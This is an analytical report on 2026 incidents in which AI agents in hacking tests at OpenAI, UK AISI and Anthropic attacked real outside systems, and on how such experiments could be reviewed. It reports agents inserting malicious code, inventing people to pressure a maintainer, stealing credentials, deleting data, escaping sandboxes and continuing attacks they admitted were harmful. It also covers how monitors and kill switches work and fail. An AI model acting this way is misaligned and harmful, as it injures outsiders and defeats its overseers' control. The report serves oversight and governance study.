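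In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. The Minnesota researchers had at least planned to warn the Linux maintainers before anyone used their flawed patches, whereas AISI could not have warned this maintainer because nobody knew what the agent was doing.

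AISI had given these agents internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and, in its own words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

It is easy to keep using an old approval when only the model changes. The exercise and its settings may look the same on paper, but a more capable agent can do much more with an open connection. A rule like the Common Rule's on changes to approved studies would help with AI tests only if a stronger model counted as a change.

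AISI also had a recent warning. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic paused all its hacking evaluations two days later, according to the trade publication Forkast. AISI's agents took their unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July. OpenAI had released few details by then, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the frustration this caused. But AISI did not need those details to ask whether agents in a similar test should have unrestricted internet access.

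Willison, the software developer who criticised the GPT-4o launch, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the missing safeguards. He wrote with hindsight, but AISI had chosen both of those settings in advance.

AISI did better once it noticed the problem. On 28 July its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests until about the end of September while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it makes decisions about risk. OpenAI's pause in early July had lasted two days.

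### Would asking the model have helped?

A cautious reviewer might have asked the model beforehand whether it would attack real people. AISI's follow-up experiments suggest its answer could have been falsely reassuring.

Agents on long tasks periodically write a summary of their work so far. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses and no internet connection, or asked it about the situation.

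After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 31%). A clear instruction therefore helped a great deal but did not reliably prevent the attack. The researchers note that such instructions would more often appear in the original prompt, where a model might treat them differently.

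Six of the seven models the researchers compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would do harm. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, three showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. Models may also behave differently if they realise a scenario is simulated, and the researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it realised this too often.

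Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) accompanied this work and examined all nine Mythos 5 runs that went wrong. Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI treats better-behaved models as a substitute for containment. UK AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

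### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic traced four more incidents to hacking exercises built by one outside partner, which Forkast identifies as the evaluation company Irregular. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, they did. Anthropic describes what happened:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
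- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, which had a similar name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found the first three only by searching about 141,000 old transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. That search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which was found in August while staff were gathering transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. AISI has also scanned about 40,000 of its past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers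 in UK cyber test*.

A reviewer who read the plan for one of Anthropic's tests would have been told that the model had no internet access, just as the board that approved GAO's fake medical device was told that the FDA had cleared it. Both statements were false and easy to check. Someone could have checked the first by trying to open a public website from inside the test environment before the model started. Dividing the work between two organisations may have made such a check less likely, because each could assume the other had done it. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without these safeguards.

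In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It said the models had attacked because they thought the targets were simulated, but it later withdrew that explanation. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it should not have relied on what the models said they believed.

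Which explanation is right matters for training future models, but a reviewer would not have needed to know. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended.

### What a reviewer could have seen beforehand

None of these reports describes an ethics or safety review of the tests before they ran. Reviews may still have taken place, since an organisation might prefer not to mention one that had approved the test. AISI's old judgement about internet access is the closest thing to such a review, but AISI does not say who made it. After the attack, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation reviewed the investigation and the planned fixes.

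The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the Mythos Preview model's behaviour before using it more widely as an agent inside the company. That review covered everyday internal use, not hacking tests. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring, so even a review of hacking tests could have missed a problem that took longer than a day to appear.

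An IRB would probably have had no remit over these tests, but a reviewer who considered outsiders would have found several warning signs.

| Warning sign | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards switched off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside systems within reach | Not directly, but agents shared a service that supplied outside software | Yes, on purpose | Yes, by mistake |
| Tasks with no known solution | 198 of 898 | Some runs seemed unsolvable because of faulty prompts | Apparently at least one exercise |
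| Live monitoring built for the test | OpenAI describes only general security alerts | None | None that caught the incidents |

The third row is the easiest to overlook because an impossible task seems wasteful rather than dangerous. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700)). Agents that could not pass honestly had a reason to keep looking for another way, and OpenAI had given some of them far more time to think than its customers' agents get. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

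OpenAI counted the 198 tasks during its investigation, and a reviewer in June might have had fewer results. But ExploitGym's creators said that some tasks might be impossible, so someone could have asked which ones no model had solved. A test of a new model has to include tasks that older models failed, so deleting every unsolved task would be a mistake. Evaluators could instead confirm that each task has a solution, or let an agent give up without penalty. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 incident shows why letting an agent give up is useful.

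A reviewer could also have asked which safeguards the test needed to remove. Evaluators have to remove filters that block hacking, or the model cannot attempt the exercise, but they can keep instructions to stay within the exercise. AISI had not told its agents to keep away from outsiders, and Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems were in scope. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that restoring the software setup and instructions from its coding product cut agents' tendency to attack outside the exercise to less than 1% of its previous level. Some of that reduction may come from the model trying less hard to hack, which would spoil the measurement, so evaluators would need to check for this.

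Some of what happened was new. OpenAI says this was the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack, and the agents used undiscovered flaws in its software. AISI had never seen an agent deceive real people so clearly without prompting. No reviewer could have described in advance how 700 agents would cooperate against Hugging Face.

However, a reviewer can limit the damage without predicting the method. These tests were meant to find out how well the models could hack, so nobody knew beforehand how strong a sandbox they could break. It would have been prudent to assume that a model might get out and to ask what it could reach. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), recommends much the same. It addresses the senior leaders who authorise hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and tells testers to work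 out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.

An initial review would have helped more at some of the three organisations than at others. AISI's open connection was a deliberate setting that any reviewer could have questioned. Anthropic's plan contained a false statement that the reviewer would have had to test. OpenAI's plan would have looked the safest because it had isolated sandboxes and no direct internet access, and a competent reviewer might well have approved it in April. OpenAI failed by letting the work continue, and then restarting it, after evidence had shown that the isolation had failed.

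### Would today's monitoring have prevented the attack?

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This kind of monitoring uses software to check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. OpenAI's claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI had used this kind of monitoring mainly on its staff's coding agents, not on research tests.

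But OpenAI revised and expanded the monitoring after the attack, when it knew what the agents had done. It also says that hindsight had made it better at finding this sort of behaviour in old records. A monitor revised in light of an incident ought to catch that incident, so catching it is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next one, which may look different.

Anthropic ran a similar check on its own incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. But another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues share Anthropic's concern that this kind of reasoning makes bad behaviour harder for monitors to catch.

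OpenAI does not give a false alarm rate either. According to METR, the company launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them would have produced hundreds of false alarms.

"More than a day" may also have been too little warning to protect every victim. The breach of Hugging Face began early on 11 July, so the page might have come as late as the early hours of 10 July. By then agents had been on the internet for two days and had already broken into the Modal customer's software. A page at that point could have protected Hugging Face but not the Modal customer, which was the first outside victim.

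An alarm only helps if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's ordinary security tools raised one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and another on 5 July. An alert from a monitor that quoted the agents' plans might have been harder to dismiss than a report of odd network traffic. But what went wrong in June is more directly addressed by OpenAI's new rule that responders should pause an experiment unless they can quickly rule out danger.

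### What the outside investigators could examine

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and a copy of the main message board. This unusually generous access allowed METR to correct the understanding of the agents' goals.

The investigation was much narrower than the incident. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its contents.

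OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed only 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR says it marked any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Its three reviewers could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. METR describes these as often unreliable, so its counts of what the agents it studied did are estimates.

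METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies and knew while drafting that its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

These limits matter more for understanding what people at OpenAI decided than what the agents did. The accounts of the May sighting, the advice on 27 June and the restart on 7 July come only from OpenAI. What they report is probably true, because a company has little reason to invent evidence that it ignored warnings. But nobody outside the company has established why the on-call staff let the run continue, whether they had the authority to stop it or who approved the restart.

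METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators, so the investigators could ask them who checked the partner's tests before the models started.

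## Who reviews risky experiments at AI developers today?

The largest AI developers have frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from a company's most capable models. They have no close equivalent of an ethics board for their experiments on models. An institutional review board examines a study before it begins, whereas developers mostly apply their frameworks to models that are finished or nearly so, mainly to judge how dangerous those models would be in other people's hands. A risky experiment can therefore start and finish before anyone has to apply the framework. OpenAI has been trying to close this gap since its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

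### Three frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it could create unprecedented ways of causing such harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.

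OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior safety staff from across the company, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend approving a release, running more tests or adding protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, but the company's leaders make the final decision.

The Safety and Security Committee ranks above the leaders. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, the committee can require stronger safeguards and halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. This gives it more power than the advisory group. The terms don't mention halting experiments, although the power to require safeguards might cover them.

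Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were sufficient. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, high-risk cases also went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The new version relies on regular published risk reports, which can cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, and provides for outside review of some reports.

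Anthropic saw no need to copy OpenAI's pause in August. It said its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was a bold claim, because less than three weeks earlier Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into outsiders' systems during tests.

Google DeepMind sets warning scores on its tests to flag models that may be approaching a dangerous level of capability. When a model reaches a warning score, company councils review and approve a response plan. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind also reviews a written safety argument before releasing a model that has reached a dangerous level. It extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

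| | OpenAI (2025 framework) | Anthropic (February 2026 policy) | Google DeepMind (September 2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | A planned release, or Critical capability during development | Regular risk reports and major releases | A warning score, a planned release or some large-scale internal use |
| Who assesses | Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic's staff, and outside reviewers in some cases | Google DeepMind's staff |
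| Who decides | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee | Company leaders, overseen by the board | Company councils |
| What outsiders see | Safety reports on released models | Risk reports, and safety reports on released models | Safety reports on released models |

At all three companies, insiders normally both assess the risk and decide how to respond. Outsiders mostly learn the result when the company releases the model, so they seldom hear about models that are never released.

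### Experiments that the frameworks can miss

Frameworks overlook some risky experiments and lead developers to run others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features that developers' policies share, a commitment to test models in a way that does not underestimate what they can do. For hacking, this means switching off safeguards and getting the best performance possible from the model. Such a test can itself hurt someone, and a framework built around release does not require anyone to review that danger first.

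OpenAI's thresholds would not have caught the July test. The framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, and in September OpenAI named an upcoming model, Astra, as the first it had placed there. The research model that attacked Hugging Face was therefore below that level, as far as OpenAI had determined, and the requirement did not apply to it. The requirement for safeguards before release did not apply either, because OpenAI never meant to release the model.

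The definition of severe harm leaves another gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, defines severe harm to include risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A test that breaks into one company's servers would normally fall far short of that threshold, but it could still do more damage than most of the studies that university boards review.

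The same document covers models that OpenAI has released, and "in some cases" models it uses internally, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. OpenAI may consult outside experts but does not promise to. The document also describes running models in sandboxes with limited outside connections by default. The July test, two months later, was designed this way, but the agents still got out.

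*All the lab's AI safety plans* and similar comparisons focus on thresholds and decision-makers, but for experiments it is more useful to ask which models the frameworks cover. Four kinds of model can fall outside a framework built around release.

Research-only models are the most obvious gap in review, since no launch will prompt one. OpenAI now says it will test models that it never releases for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. These include "teachers", models whose answers it uses to train other models. Anthropic's risk reports and Google DeepMind's rules on internal use can cover unreleased models too, but a short experiment on a research model might not count as large-scale use or add enough risk to appear in a report.

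Developers save intermediate versions of a model during training. An intermediate version may be more dangerous than the final product because it has learned to hack but not yet to stay within its instructions. OpenAI has said since August that it needs to measure misalignment in these versions too.

OpenAI now supervises capability evaluations much more closely if they involve powerful models with tools. The company has also built a safer way to test for the July behaviour. It gives models the hardest hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with tempting security systems nearby, and watches whether they attack those systems instead of doing the task. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, unless the model recognised that it was in a simulation.

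The last kind is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. They then tested whether ordinary safety training would remove this behaviour, and it often did not. Such work is valuable because developers cannot wait for deception to arise naturally before testing their methods. But an alarm that goes off whenever a model misbehaves will go off constantly in a study of misbehaviour, so the researchers have a good reason to switch it off. Neither of OpenAI's main announcements in August mentions these models, though the company's monitoring rule would apply to one that was powerful enough and had tools.

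The frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes, so they do not cover studies of users, such as a test of a chatbot's tone. Some of these studies do go before an ethics board. An IRB approved a four-week trial in 2025 in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied how using ChatGPT affected the wellbeing of nearly 1,000 people, and Google DeepMind has its own Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee. But formal trials with recruited participants, especially those with a university partner, are the studies most likely to reach a board. None of the three companies appears to have a public rule requiring IRB review of every experiment on its users. The four checks OpenAI described for its flattering GPT-4o update included an A/B test on real users but no ethics review.

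### What OpenAI has changed since August

OpenAI's new safeguards focus on detecting problems during an experiment and stopping it. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

OpenAI's most specific rule covers severe alerts, such as a sign that a model has crossed a critical security boundary. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

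The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run need not stop. Under the new rule, if the system had rated the alert as severe, they would have had to pause the run even after finding the cause, because the alert was genuine. OpenAI was still working out its severity levels in late August, and someone might have given the June alert a low rating.

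OpenAI was not monitoring the model behind the July attack because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, the requirement has covered every use of Astra with tools.

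The system first uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces. It passes anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches, which gives a project's staff a reason to argue that their model is below the threshold. OpenAI must also estimate a new model's capability before it finishes testing the model, and its estimate was wrong in the case that led to the rule.

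The two-week training pause after the attack is easier to confirm than the rules. It was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had another reason to pause. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Fortune notes that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point. It is hard to tell how much the company would have done because of the threshold alone.

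On 26 August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of safe behaviour. Two days later it restarted what seems to be the same run, saying that the new security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Staff had been gathering evidence for weeks, so the quick restart does not mean that the evidence was inadequate. But OpenAI has not said who approved the restart, although its new rules were supposed to clarify this kind of decision.

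In November OpenAI added a central off switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research task in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A monitor, or a person, decides that a job should stop and sends its identification number to Control Room.
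2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If it does not, the software refuses, and the agent can do nothing more.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of rechecking each one. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software blocks all requests until Control Room is working again. So an agent could not escape the system just by crashing it, as agents crashed one of OpenAI's internal services in July.

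This is a large improvement on July, when staff took hours to begin shutting down the runs. Cutting off a model's output stops the agent from making new decisions, but a program the agent has already planted on someone else's computer could keep running.

OpenAI also relies less on people making the right decision. By November, its monitors could pause some jobs automatically. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

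| Change | Position by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pause if staff cannot dismiss a severe alert in 30 minutes | In force since August, according to OpenAI |
| Clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run | Promised in August; OpenAI has not named who approves restarts |
| Monitoring of powerful models that use tools | Required since August, according to OpenAI |
| Hold on the largest training run | Apparently lifted on 28 August |
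| Control Room | In use for all research on frontier models, according to 凤凰网 |
| Safety documents before a training run can continue | A goal; OpenAI is still writing the framework |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI thinks companies should have to produce safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". If OpenAI made this compulsory and gave someone the power to reject a weak argument, its process would be much closer to a review of the experiment itself.

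Almost all the evidence that these reforms are working comes from OpenAI, and one press report is less favorable. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it. OpenAI's August targets allow about an hour in total, with 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 to dismiss it or pause. If those targets were already in effect, the response took two and a half times as long as it should have, and if they were not, the incident shows why OpenAI needed them.

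Better evidence may come from outsiders. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessing its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest, a way to resolve disputes and rules for publication. The assessors could check whether staff actually pause experiments after 30 minutes. But OpenAI set up this pilot voluntarily, and assessing a company's monitoring is different from approving its experiments before they run.

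OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, most of which dates from 2023, according to Constantin. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that the rules did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and so did not commit it to much. One test of the new version will be whether it fixes this weakness.

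### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not the developer releases them. Large developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

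SB 53 can apply to a model never meant for release, but the state does not approve experiments, and the summaries that developers send it are not public. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so a developer's summary can omit an experiment that might harm a single company. The Act does not cover small research models, regardless of how they behave.

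OpenAI also seems to read its duty narrowly. The Act requires a framework to address risks from internal use, "including" those from a model evading oversight. OpenAI's compliance document covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk of a model evading oversight. The Preparedness Framework may cover the rest, but OpenAI can change it more freely.

The European Union's AI Act excludes models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, and most research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Once providers place the most powerful general-purpose models on the market, they must assess risks, secure their systems and report serious incidents. The Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out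 that the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face never reached the market, so the duty to report may not have applied to it. The duties might cover GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the attack if that model was on sale in Europe at the time.

A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. This commitment can cover intermediate versions of a model that will eventually go on sale, but it does not clearly cover models that will never be sold.

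New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

| Law | Status at the end of 2026 | Does it reach a model never meant for release? |
|---|---|---|
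| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, if the model is large enough, but only for catastrophic risks |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force for general-purpose models; the code is voluntary | Generally not |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably, on similar terms to California's |

None of these laws gives anyone outside the company the power to block a dangerous test, a power the Common Rule gives IRBs over studies of human subjects. Officials can still use their general powers after something goes wrong. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and that 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Those records would help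 outsiders find out why an experiment went wrong, but wouldn't let them stop it beforehand.

### When the result itself is dangerous

Every safeguard described so far is meant to stop a model from doing something harmful during an experiment. But an experiment can be dangerous even if the model behaves perfectly. In one such case, disclosed in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when each separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

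In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies disclosed weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms but did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods. They told the US government before telling the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies nevertheless moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

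A sandbox offers little protection here. It can keep an agent off the internet, but the dangerous output is a few pages of mathematics that an employee could read, copy or leak. A reviewer would need to ask who can see the model's answers, where the company stores them and whom it will tell if the experiment succeeds. An IRB would be poorly suited to ask these questions, because its remit excludes the long-range effects of new knowledge. AI developers' frameworks are more relevant because they cover what people could do with a model's abilities, but they mostly address the risks of releasing the model rather than those of finding the answer.

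The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' statement did not announce a pause. The agency has good reason to worry about a leak, and few bodies are better able to judge the mathematics. But it is not a neutral reviewer, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, and a secret weakness can help it break them.

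The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies' own account that two of them found weaknesses separately supports her argument. A third developer might well do the same, and it may not tell anyone.

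## What would help reviewers catch harmful AI experiments?

The AI test incidents of 2026 had different causes: an outdated approval at AISI, a false statement about the test environment at Anthropic and a failure to stop at OpenAI. No single reform would have prevented them all. Reformers have proposed remedies for each, mostly by reasoning from what went wrong, but hardly anyone has tried the remedies on AI experiments and measured the results.

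### Review triggered by danger to anyone

If reviewers start by asking whether an experiment has research subjects, they will miss most dangerous AI experiments, which have none. The obvious remedy is to ask whether the experiment could harm anyone. Stanford's funding condition covers harm to society at large, but not accidents during the experiment.

An incident in October 2026 shows what reviewers could catch by asking the broader question. Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. Neely (2026) writes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that they probed for hidden pages, tried to slip commands into the site's database and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they noticed, found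 the real site's numerical address and went back twice. They accessed no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

By then the July attacks were public knowledge, and a reviewer could have asked about the impossible task and the agents' access to other people's websites. Epoch has proposed that evaluators should, at a minimum, get informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report on it fully afterwards. Consent works when testers know whose system the agents will use, but they can't ask the owner of a website that nobody expected the agents to visit.

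A broad trigger would flag many experiments for review, since almost any experiment could conceivably hurt someone. A short list of questions would keep this manageable: whether the model can reach outside systems, which safeguards are off, whether each task has a solution, and who is watching. Staff could answer in minutes, and software could check some of the answers. For example, it could block a supposedly offline test if a public website loaded, though this would not reveal an unknown weakness like the one OpenAI's agents exploited. UK AISI has adopted part of this approach. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and they check that the intended solution works.

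### Fresh review for a more capable model

An approval can go out of date without anyone changing the test, as AISI's did. Approval should therefore expire when the model changes, or when agents get more time, new tools or wider network access.

Irregular, the evaluation company that built the exercise behind Anthropic's incidents, invented a company name for the target and checked that it did not belong to anyone, but the check missed a little-known real website. Several customers' models then attacked that website in a handful of runs. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* recommends revalidating tests before each run, partly because somebody could register a website under a fictional company's name at any time.

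Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models and deliver results. A two-day review before each test would nearly double the wait. It makes more sense to review the design once, then ask only what each new model could do with the same access that the last one could not.

Nobody knows how capable a model is until someone tests it, and OpenAI's estimate in July was too low. Under a cautious rule, staff would assume that every new model is more capable than the last, test it first without an internet connection, and allow access only after reading the results. The first tests would be somewhat less realistic. As Irregular points out, real attackers use the internet, so an offline test may underestimate the danger.

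### Independent reviewers who can stop a test

Reviewers who recognise a danger can do little about it if the people running the experiment can overrule them. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has proposed a solution borrowed from finance. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he recommends an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors.

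Most outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. In Schuett's scheme, a chief risk officer tells them how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how much to trust that assessment. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company was following its own safety framework. They could also challenge evaluators who played down a worrying result, and give whistleblowers someone to approach.

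Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that audits cause these benefits, since well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett acknowledges that auditors add friction, that management can capture them, and that they may not be skilled enough to spot bad practice. An audit would also be too slow to halt an experiment in progress. It would be useful for finding problems beforehand, such as weekend staff not knowing whether they can halt an experiment.

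Schuett also co-wrote *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), which considers a board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Whether a board's decisions bind the company matters a great deal. The board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, could only advise. Most of its members opposed a trial of drones armed with Tasers, but in June 2022, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine members resigned, which led the company to pause the project but effectively ended the board after three years. Its successor gives feedback on a limited number of products.

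A committee that meets monthly cannot stop a test on a Saturday night, so someone on duty needs the power to do it. A deputy needs that power too. Neely notes that Trajectory had a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. One sensible arrangement would let anyone on duty pause a test but require someone outside the project to approve a restart. A false alarm would then waste some hours of work, but the team that wanted the results could not decide alone that the danger had passed.

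### Testing the reviewers

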